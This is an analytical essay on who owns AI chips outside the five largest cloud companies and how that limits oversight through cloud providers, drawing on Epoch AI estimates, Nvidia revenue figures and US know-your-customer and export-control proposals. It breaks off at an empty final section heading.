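# AI chips owned outside the major cloud companies, and the limits of oversight through cloud providers

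## How oversight through cloud providers works and why ownership matters

Provider-based oversight means enforcing AI rules through companies that rent out computing power. Developers train and run advanced AI models on clusters of specialised processors called AI chips, which many rent because large data centres are so expensive to build. The provider learns who its customers are, measures how much computing power they use and can cut them off. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed that providers use these abilities to help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce anti-money-laundering laws.

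AI chips have several kinds of owner. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre companies, here meaning Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A neocloud, such as the American company CoreWeave, is a smaller cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. In a sovereign AI project, a state buys or sponsors computing capacity for national use. Some AI developers and ordinary enterprises are owner-operators, meaning they buy chips and run them for their own use. An owner-operator needs no cloud contract, so no cloud company holds its records or can close its account.

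### The four roles of a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a compute provider, its term for any firm that makes computing power available for AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Most cloud customers never use anything close to frontier-capable compute, meaning clusters of AI chips large and well connected enough to train or run the most capable models, so the closer checks would apply to a small number of corporate customers.

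As a securer, the provider protects customers' models and data from theft. To do this, it needs to control the premises, hardware and network, using measures such as guards, locks, up-to-date firmware, separation between customers and firewalls. It does not need to know what any customer is computing. Customers remain responsible for their own software, passwords and staff, and a careless customer can defeat the provider's protections. Heim and colleagues judge the usual measures good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups.

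Record keeping takes the least new effort, because providers already log names, payment details and network addresses, along with the chips each customer has and the hours it has them. Many also log how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. They need these records for billing and maintenance. The number of chips and the hours are much harder for a customer to fake than a name or an address, because the provider's own systems allocate both. Those two figures are enough for a rough estimate of the customer's total computing, which is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the seconds of use and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Using this method, Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent of peak speed, to perform 10^26 operations. That was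 the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim, starting with who they are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. A KYC check establishes a customer's identity and who owns or controls it, before or during a service. The provider can then compare the customer's account of its work with how the machines behave. A frontier training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet.

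Experiments partly support this kind of detection. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 chip workloads, that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They add that researchers mostly ran such test workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a training run, with some loss of efficiency, or split it among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

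A cloud provider ordinarily cannot read the code, training data or model in a customer's run, and it cannot tell whether the developer ran a legally required safety test. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), Microsoft and Amazon let customers hold their own encryption keys. Both companies, like Google, also offer confidential computing, which uses isolated hardware to hide data from the cloud operator even during processing. Their contracts also restrict when staff may look at customer data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use.

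The US Constitution may also limit oversight through cloud providers. Lu argues that the government can probably require providers to report usage figures, but that an order to open encrypted content could be an unreasonable search, and an order to write decryption tools could be compelled speech. Courts have not settled how far a user's expectation of privacy in encrypted cloud data extends.

The provider can act as an enforcer because it controls the machines. It can withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a training run, shrink a customer's allocation, or close the account. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible, since providers already do it. Stopping one model while the customer's other work continues is harder, because the provider would have to see the code or data to know which model is running.

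### What a sale ends

AI chips are easier to oversee when they are rented through the cloud than when they are sold, because a cloud provider delivers computing power hour by hour and can refuse to continue. Heim and Egan (2023) explained the difference to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. A government that controls sales can choose the first country of destination and vet the first buyer. After delivery, in their account, it can't directly control resale, see what the chips compute or halt them, though it can still punish any violation it finds. A cloud provider can recheck a customer's identity during the contract, monitor how much computing power the customer uses, and end the service when circumstances change. Heim and Egan noted that restrictions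 built into the hardware, which were then a subject of research, might allow some control over chips after they are sold.

American export law nevertheless developed around sales. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, and a re-export is a shipment of that item from one foreign country to another. BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Remote access is the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. BIS had advised that a company supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules because it shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could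 therefore still rent one. For years, BIS could forbid sales, even though it could not track chips once they were sold, but it did not restrict rentals, which the provider could have stopped at any time.

BIS has since narrowed that gap with its remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Even the owner or operator of chips already installed abroad must now get authorisation before using them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that Congress has authorised BIS to impose every part of the rule. If the rule stands, whoever owns or operates a chip can have a legal duty to BIS long after its sale. But the duty doesn't enable BIS to monitor the chips or shut them off. Someone has to notice the change of use, and whoever holds the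 chips has to comply or face a penalty afterwards.

### Five positions around a chip

AI chips can involve parties other than the owner and the renter. The owner holds title to the chips. The operator runs the machines, which includes granting access to them and monitoring their performance. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling; a landlord that rents space to customers who bring their own machines is called a colocation operator. The renting customer uses the chips under contract. The end user uses a model that runs on the chips, perhaps through a chat application, and may not know who owns them.

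BIS took account of such divisions in January 2025, when it revised a scheme of advance approvals for data centres that it has since rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes arrangements in which separate parties own the building, guard it, own the chips, handle cybersecurity and use the computing power. One company can also fill several of these roles. A hyperscaler with its own chips in its own building is owner, operator and landlord, while a neocloud may own and operate chips in someone else's data centre. In a sovereign AI project, a state-backed company could own the chips and have a foreign firm operate them.

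Oversight through cloud providers depends on the chips' operator being separate from the customer who rents them. The operator holds the records and can cut off access, and it is useful to a regulator to the extent that its interests differ from the customer's. A developer that buys and runs its own chips is both operator and customer. Heim and colleagues count a firm that uses its chips internally as a compute provider too, so that it cannot escape its duties by declaring that it has no customers. But they concede that such a firm has a motive to misreport, which weakens verification and enforcement. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, and rules modelled on those for corporations that run their own banks.

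A rental contract also doesn't guarantee an independent check. A provider with a large financial stake in a customer benefits from that customer's rapid progress, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic as examples.

### One thousand chips in four arrangements

Oversight of a cluster of 1,000 H100s, for example, depends heavily on who fills which position. Analysts commonly measure mixed stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. A chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two.

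US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. An H100 has about the same TPP, based on a calculation by the news site TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips, and is about 16 million for the example cluster.

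| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who knows the location | Who knows the workload | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a hyperscaler | The hyperscaler knows its customer; the customer may know the end users | The hyperscaler | The customer in full, the hyperscaler in outline | The customer; the hyperscaler, by closing the account |
| Rented from a neocloud abroad | The neocloud, as far as its KYC checks reach | The neocloud | The customer in full, the neocloud in outline | The customer; the neocloud, on its own decision or under an order that binds it |
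| Owned, in colocation space | The owner; the landlord knows only its tenant | The owner and the landlord | The owner; the landlord sees little beyond power draw | The owner; the landlord, by cutting the power, if the contract or the law allows |
| Owned, in the owner's own building | The owner | The owner; the seller knows the delivery address | The owner | The owner; the state, if it has the legal power and can reach the site |

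Suppose that a start-up rents the cluster from a hyperscaler for 90 days. The hyperscaler can estimate from the order alone how much computation the start-up can do. A thousand chips at 10^15 operations a second, running for 7.8 million seconds at 34 per cent of peak speed, perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the cluster would take about eleven months to reach. Reaching 10^26 would take more than nine years, or nearly fifteen on the more cautious arithmetic behind the 60,000-chip estimate. The hyperscaler can therefore rule out a frontier training run on this cluster without looking at any of the start-up's data. But it would have to learn from other providers whether the start-up had rented more chips elsewhere.

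A neocloud abroad can make the same calculation and close the same account. But if it has no business in the United States, an American regulator that wants to make it do so depends largely on the host country's government or on the neocloud's need for more American chips. The remote-access rule relies on that need for chips. Its threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, so a neocloud that rented the whole cluster to a company headquartered in China would need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the same applies if the direct customer comes from elsewhere but trains or provides models for a Chinese company. The rule's effect therefore depends on how well the neocloud knows its customers and their customers. The rule also does not address safety, since it puts no limit on what a French or Indian company trains for itself.

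How customers rent machines affects what either kind of provider can see. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they run all the software themselves. The provider can then no longer use software to see what happens inside each machine. According to Heim and colleagues, it still controls the network and can use power consumption and the traffic between machines to estimate how much computing takes place.

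In colocation space, the tenant owns the machines, and the landlord has no reason to hold a password for them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that even data-centre operators that supply the computing themselves have little information about its use, chiefly the number and type of chips, the times of use and the volume of internet traffic. A landlord would normally see less than that. It can meter electricity, which may be more useful than it seems. Heim, Fist and colleagues cite classifiers that recognised types of high-performance computing from power draw alone, with accuracy close to that of the MIT experiments. Nobody has shown that this works on a tenant who is trying to hide. If the tenant rents its chips onward, the landlord may also never learn that the real users exist. The landlord's means of enforcement is crude, since cutting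 the power stops lawful and unlawful work together.

Once the cluster is in the owner's own building, outsiders have only limited evidence about it. The seller has a delivery address, which goes out of date if the owner moves or resells the chips, and the electricity company sees a large load. An inspector could count the machines and demand the owner's logs. Location verification, which uses signals from the chip or its server, could confirm that the cluster has not moved, but it would not show whether the chips are doing forbidden work.

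Ownership outside the largest cloud companies weakens provider-based oversight wherever it removes an operator with interests of its own. The size of the loss depends on how much frontier-capable compute these owners hold and whether governments can supervise them directly. Governments could easily find and inspect a handful of very large owners, but not thousands of smaller ones. Outside ownership may also strengthen the case for controls on the chip itself, which would stay with the chip through every resale and would not need a cloud company's cooperation. However, these controls would have to withstand owners who possess the hardware and may want to defeat them, and they may not work on existing chips, as registration of owners, inspections and duties on landlords would.

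## How much AI compute the five largest companies own

The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, data centres and developers behind AI, put their share at over 70 per cent in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In a quarterly analysis of the same data, Epoch AI estimates that the share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. It should have fallen if chips had been spreading to a wider set of owners.

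Epoch AI has also published lower figures, with the share rising from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. The gap between two-thirds and 71 per cent is too large to be rounding, and Epoch AI doesn't explain it. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the dataset, which Epoch AI updates over time. Both show a rise of about the same size. Epoch AI's quarterly analysis stops at the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final.

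### What Epoch AI counts

The dataset covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, the American chip designer AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI believes these make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The dataset leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so it slightly understates how much the five largest owners have.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Google's own AI chips are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and one TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance also depends on memory and software. The conversion matters most for Google, since TPUs account for almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

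Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally, to mean control. When a developer rents chips, it assigns them to the cloud company. When a technology company shares ownership with outside investors, as the AI developer xAI does at one of its data centres near Memphis, Epoch AI assigns the chips to the technology company. The dataset doesn't record which country the chips are in, so it doesn't show which government could inspect them.

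Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners, because Nvidia sells to many customers and often through server manufacturers. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold, mainly from Nvidia's revenue and average chip prices. It then divides them among buyers using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta. For 2025, Epoch AI attributed about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 per cent to Oracle.

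It also accounts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips.

For the other chip designers, Epoch AI mostly uses simpler rules. It attributes all TPUs to Google and all Amazon-designed chips to Amazon through 2025, because it knew of no completed deliveries to outside buyers. It assigns all Huawei chips to China.

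The estimate is uncertain partly because Nvidia uses two terms for its largest customers. In some quarters it said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue, and in another it gave a similar figure for "hyperscalers". Epoch AI assumes that only the second term includes Meta. If both do, the five companies bought closer to 50 than 60 per cent of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and their share of all AI compute is four or five percentage points lower than estimated.

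Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty in its estimates by running simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Its interval for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Comparisons between Nvidia's customers are more reliable than the count for each customer, because an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total output would raise or lower all the counts together.

### A smaller share of a larger stock

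If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of all AI compute, the world had roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. The 29 per cent outside the five hyperscalers would then be about 5.8 million. On the lower estimate, in which the five own two-thirds, the share outside them would be about 6.7 million.

The total for early 2024 is harder to find, but Epoch AI's estimates imply an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, or 7 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's AI chips. This implies that Nvidia sold nearly 7 million in those nine months, and about 9 million in the full year if the last quarter only matched the average of the other three. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, which puts 2024 at a little over 3 million.

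On these figures, Nvidia alone added at least 11 million H100-equivalents between the end of March 2024 and the end of 2025. Subtracting these from 20 million leaves at most 9 million in early 2024. The outside share was then 37 per cent, or at most about 3.3 million.

The true figure was probably well below that, since the subtraction leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei added in the same period. If three-quarters of Google's TPU capacity was also added after March 2024, the upper limit falls to about 2.2 million. The outside stock therefore grew by at least three-quarters in 21 months and probably more than doubled, while its share of the total fell from 37 to 29 per cent.

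The amount of AI compute owned outside the five companies matters for oversight, as well as its share of the total. Heim, Fist and colleagues estimated that a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would need 60,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, the stock outside the five companies was nearly 100 times that. No single training run could have used most of it, because it was split among different owners and data centres. But a few owners each had far more than 60,000 H100-equivalents.

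### Who owns the remainder

Epoch AI can identify the owners of less than half of the outside stock. The table combines its estimates with the world total of 20 million. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from 5.8 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, official purchases | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
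| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | Under 1% |
| All others | About 3.3 million | 16% |

The Chinese figure covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on rated speed. Legal sales have since resumed on a modest scale. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, out of data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

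Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also took the equivalent of between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. It believes that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so these chips are probably counted in the last row of the table. At 1.6 million, they would make up almost half of that row.

The estimates for CoreWeave and xAI are based more on power capacity than on sales. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity during 2024, or about 1,470 watts per chip, including its share of supporting equipment. Epoch AI adjusted that figure for newer chips and applied it to CoreWeave's growth from 360 to 850 megawatts in 2025. It then added chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. For xAI, Epoch AI used the capacity of two data centres near Memphis.

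Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI can't assign. Sovereign AI projects brought in about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds outside the United States. Adding a "sovereign" share to a "neocloud" share would therefore count many chips twice.

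The enterprise share is almost unknown. Epoch AI lists scientific laboratories and enterprises that buy chips for control or data privacy, but it has no full breakdown. If neoclouds do own more than half of the last row, then enterprises, laboratories and everyone else in it own less than 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 per cent of the world total. Smuggled chips would lower that figure further. Tesla, one of the few enterprises to have disclosed its holdings, had 0.6 per cent. Ordinary companies running chips on their own premises therefore probably hold a small part of the world's compute, but there could still be enough of them to make inspection difficult.

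### Nvidia's sales in 2026

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of what has happened since. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) began dividing its data-centre revenue into two categories. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, while "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises. Nvidia doesn't name the hyperscale companies in its definition, so they may not exactly match Epoch AI's five. These figures also don't separate enterprise purchases from those of neoclouds within ACIE.

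Nvidia's revenue from buyers outside hyperscale grew quickly over the year to October 2026, but from an unusually low starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that hyperscale revenue grew 71 per cent over that year, while ACIE revenue grew 195 per cent. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) calculates that ACIE's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31 to 44 per cent. However, growth rates that S&P Global (2026) published for the July 2026 quarter imply that ACIE already had 41 per cent in July 2025.

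| Quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue | ACIE revenue | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (from growth rates) | $24.1 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 (from growth rates) | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The share has barely moved since April 2026. The venture capitalist Tunguz links the small drop in October to tighter financing from Nvidia, which many smaller buyers depend on (*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, 2026). But a change of about one point in a single quarter is weak evidence for this link. Nvidia expects the share to rise, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, forecasts that ACIE will be "roughly half" of the data-centre business (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO says about half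 of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, 2026).

Nvidia also seems to have changed the categories soon after introducing them. CIO Dive reported hyperscale revenue of $38 billion for the April 2026 quarter, half of the data-centre total. Three months later, Kress said that hyperscale revenue had grown 13 per cent since April, as Tunguz quotes her. Growth of 13 per cent to $48.7 billion implies April revenue of about $43 billion, so Nvidia had apparently moved about $5 billion of April's sales from ACIE to hyperscale. Comparing the original April split with October's would therefore show a fall in outside buying that didn't happen.

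A share of Nvidia's revenue also differs from a share of installed compute, because revenue covers one quarter's purchases and the installed stock has built up over years. Revenue also includes networking equipment, which made up $15 billion of the $75 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in April 2026, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It excludes the TPUs that Google makes for itself. Some of the chips Nvidia has sold are still with server assemblers or waiting for a data centre to open.

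Hyperscale customers get discounts, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. By Epoch AI's formula, the 56 per cent of revenue that came from hyperscale in October 2026 would buy 57 to 59 per cent of the chips. That is only slightly less than the 60 per cent of Nvidia's compute that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. If the mix of chip designers stayed the same, sales at this rate would give the five about 70 per cent of new compute, compared with 71 per cent of the existing stock. Ownership has probably stopped concentrating, but Nvidia's figures don't show a clear reversal.

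Google could raise or lower the five companies' share of AI compute. Some analysts expect it to double its TPU output in 2026, which would increase the share if Google kept the chips. But Google has also begun to sell TPU systems, and developers such as Anthropic have ordered TPUs to own outright.

Much of the growth in ACIE comes from companies that rent out chips. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds more than tripled in the year to the April 2026 quarter. Sovereign AI revenue also more than tripled in the October results, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. Many of these new owners are cloud providers and could check their customers, but a regulator would have to deal with more companies, and fewer of them would be American.

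### Owning chips and using them

Cloud customers cannot use all the chips that the five hyperscalers own. Meta has no cloud division, so it has few or no outside customers to check. Epoch AI's estimates imply that each of the four largest hyperscalers owns at least four times as much Nvidia compute as xAI. On those estimates, Meta owns at least 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 per cent of the world total.

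The other hyperscalers keep part of their compute for their own work. Google divides its chips among cloud customers, its AI lab Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models. Epoch AI can't tell whether cloud rental, internal labs or other products use the most compute across the group.

Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds and passes the capacity on to its own customers. The chips Microsoft rents count as owned outside the five. Microsoft knows who is using them, but the neocloud may know only that its customer is Microsoft. Checks on the users would therefore depend on Microsoft, even though it doesn't own the chips.

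Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) separately estimates who uses AI compute. It covers the five American developers with the most, and includes everything they use for research, training and serving models to customers. OpenAI's figure is the best supported because OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

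| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
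| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, accounted for 48 per cent of the five developers' compute. The other three used the remaining 52 per cent, most of which belonged to them or their parent companies. So even among the leading developers, where oversight matters most, only about half of the compute came from a separate company that could check the developer's claims or cut off its access.

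Whether an AI developer relied on an outside compute provider had little to do with whether a hyperscaler owned the chips. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory both ran mainly on hyperscaler-owned chips, but neither used an outside provider for most of its work. OpenAI did use an outside provider when it ran on CoreWeave, which is not one of the five companies.

### How much compute providers could oversee

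The compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent is the most certain part of what cloud providers can oversee. At the end of 2025, the two developers rented about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the world total. If both were at the bottom of Epoch AI's intervals, the figure would be 2.1 million, or about 10 per cent. The total that cloud providers can oversee must be higher, because many smaller customers also rent chips.

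Estimating a ceiling takes more assumptions. The five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting 2.2 million for Meta and 1.6 million for Google DeepMind leaves 10.4 million, or 52 per cent of the world total, that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could in principle have rented to others. Adding CoreWeave brings the share to 56 per cent. If smaller neoclouds own half of the 3.3 million that Epoch AI can't assign to an owner, and all of them take part, the share reaches about 65 per cent.

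Provider-based oversight could therefore have covered between 15 and 65 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The upper figure is generous because it includes every chip that Google uses for search and advertising, and every chip that Amazon and Microsoft use internally, as if cloud customers could rent them. It also depends on small neoclouds in many countries checking their customers as carefully as the largest American companies would. It excludes Chinese cloud companies, which rent out chips but are unlikely to enforce American or European rules.

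Governments could go further by requiring companies to report on their own use, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Adding back Meta's and DeepMind's chips would raise the ceiling to about 84 per cent, but for the additional 19 percentage points, the company filing the reports would also be running the models.

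## The US proposals to identify cloud customers and register large clusters

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American companies report their own large clusters, whether or not they rent them out. Neither proposal appears to have become a binding rule.

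### From cybercrime to AI training

The customer checks began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to other servers before investigators can trace them. Trump instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. IaaS providers rent out servers, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The department asked for comments that September and received 21, according to its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule that eventually followed. Some commenters predicted that hackers would get around the checks.

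In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed using customer checks to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI and to close the gap in export controls that let barred buyers rent chips. They recommended a threshold of computing power that would cover frontier developers but not ordinary customers, and that would change with the technology. The government would give cloud providers clear instructions on what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would need enough expertise to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, because customers could otherwise avoid American checks by renting abroad.

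President Biden extended the scheme to AI with executive order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He instructed the Commerce Department to make American providers report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and report the same kind of training. A separate provision would require any company or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

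At the end of 2025, the five leading American AI developers or their parent companies owned about half of the compute the developers were using. Many people had expected AI developers to rent their chips. In 2023, the newsletter Interconnected argued that only a handful of cloud companies mattered, whereas the United States had more than 4,000 banks, and that most of the large cloud companies knew how to comply with complex rules because they already served banks. It expected only an occasional rich or compliance-sensitive enterprise to buy its own chips.

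### What a cloud provider would have had to do

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 covered any "US person" offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American companies, their foreign branches and American resellers. An American neocloud such as CoreWeave would have had the same basic duties as Amazon. The proposal also covered bare-metal rentals and free trials. But it did not count foreign subsidiaries of American companies as providers, since commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. An American cloud company could therefore have avoided some of the checks by serving foreign customers through a foreign subsidiary with its own data centre.

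Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places where the customer would use the service. It would also log the IP addresses the customer used to reach the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would need to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who substantially controlled it or held at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would then check these identities, using documents or other evidence, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

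The proposal would have exempted American customers once they showed that they and their beneficial owners were American, even if they rented 100,000 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, are both American. Unlike the scheme that Egan and Heim had recommended, the proposal set no minimum size for the identity checks, so a foreign student renting one small server would have had to go through them.

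The proposal required two kinds of report. Every year, providers would certify that their programmes met the rules, list their foreign resellers and give details of foreign accounts they could not verify. They would not routinely send the government the names of verified customers, which they would keep mainly to answer later requests from law enforcement.

Providers would also have to report when a foreign person trained a large AI model and give the customer's identifying details. The Commerce Department left how large a model must be to later guidance. A provider could not avoid this duty by ignoring the facts, because the proposal defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that such training was taking place, and the department could infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

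Providers' duties to refuse service were narrower. Each provider would have to set out when it would reject a customer it could not identify, what the customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close the account. It would have to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed failures in its own checks. The Commerce Secretary could also order providers to block or restrict accounts from a particular country or person linked to malicious cyber activity. Without such an order, a provider could keep serving an identified Chinese customer, even one training a very large model, as long as it reported the training.

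The customer-identification proposal still appears to be pending in late 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, describes it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). In spring 2026, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers (*Closing the Remote Access Loop*).

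The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the presidential instruction behind both the AI training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. It did not affect the 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could still finalise the basic identity checks. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule requires some data centres to check their customers, but it relies on export-control law.

### Shenzhen University

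Unless the law requires checks, cloud companies decide whether to make them. Shenzhen University, a Chinese institution with government links, used Amazon Web Services to access Nvidia A100 and H100 chips that export controls barred it from buying. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the arrangement came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

The case weakens the assumption that hyperscalers will police their customers voluntarily, but it does not prove that Amazon was careless. BIS did not restrict rentals at the time, so Amazon may have known who the customer was and seen no reason to object. Alternatively, its ordinary checks may have missed a public university whose purchase appeared in procurement records. Cloud companies collect information about customers, particularly large ones, but they have little reason to turn away lawful business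 or tell the government about it.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that know-your-customer (KYC) rules would have closed the gap that let such access go undetected. The 2024 proposal would have closed only part of it. Amazon would have had to identify the university and keep a record. It would have had to report the university to the Commerce Department only if the university trained a large enough model, and could have continued the rental after reporting it.

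To stop the rental, the government would have needed to ban it as well as require customer checks. By spring 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act and the Senate was considering it. The act would extend export controls to chips used over a network. To comply, a cloud company would need to know who its customers were.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

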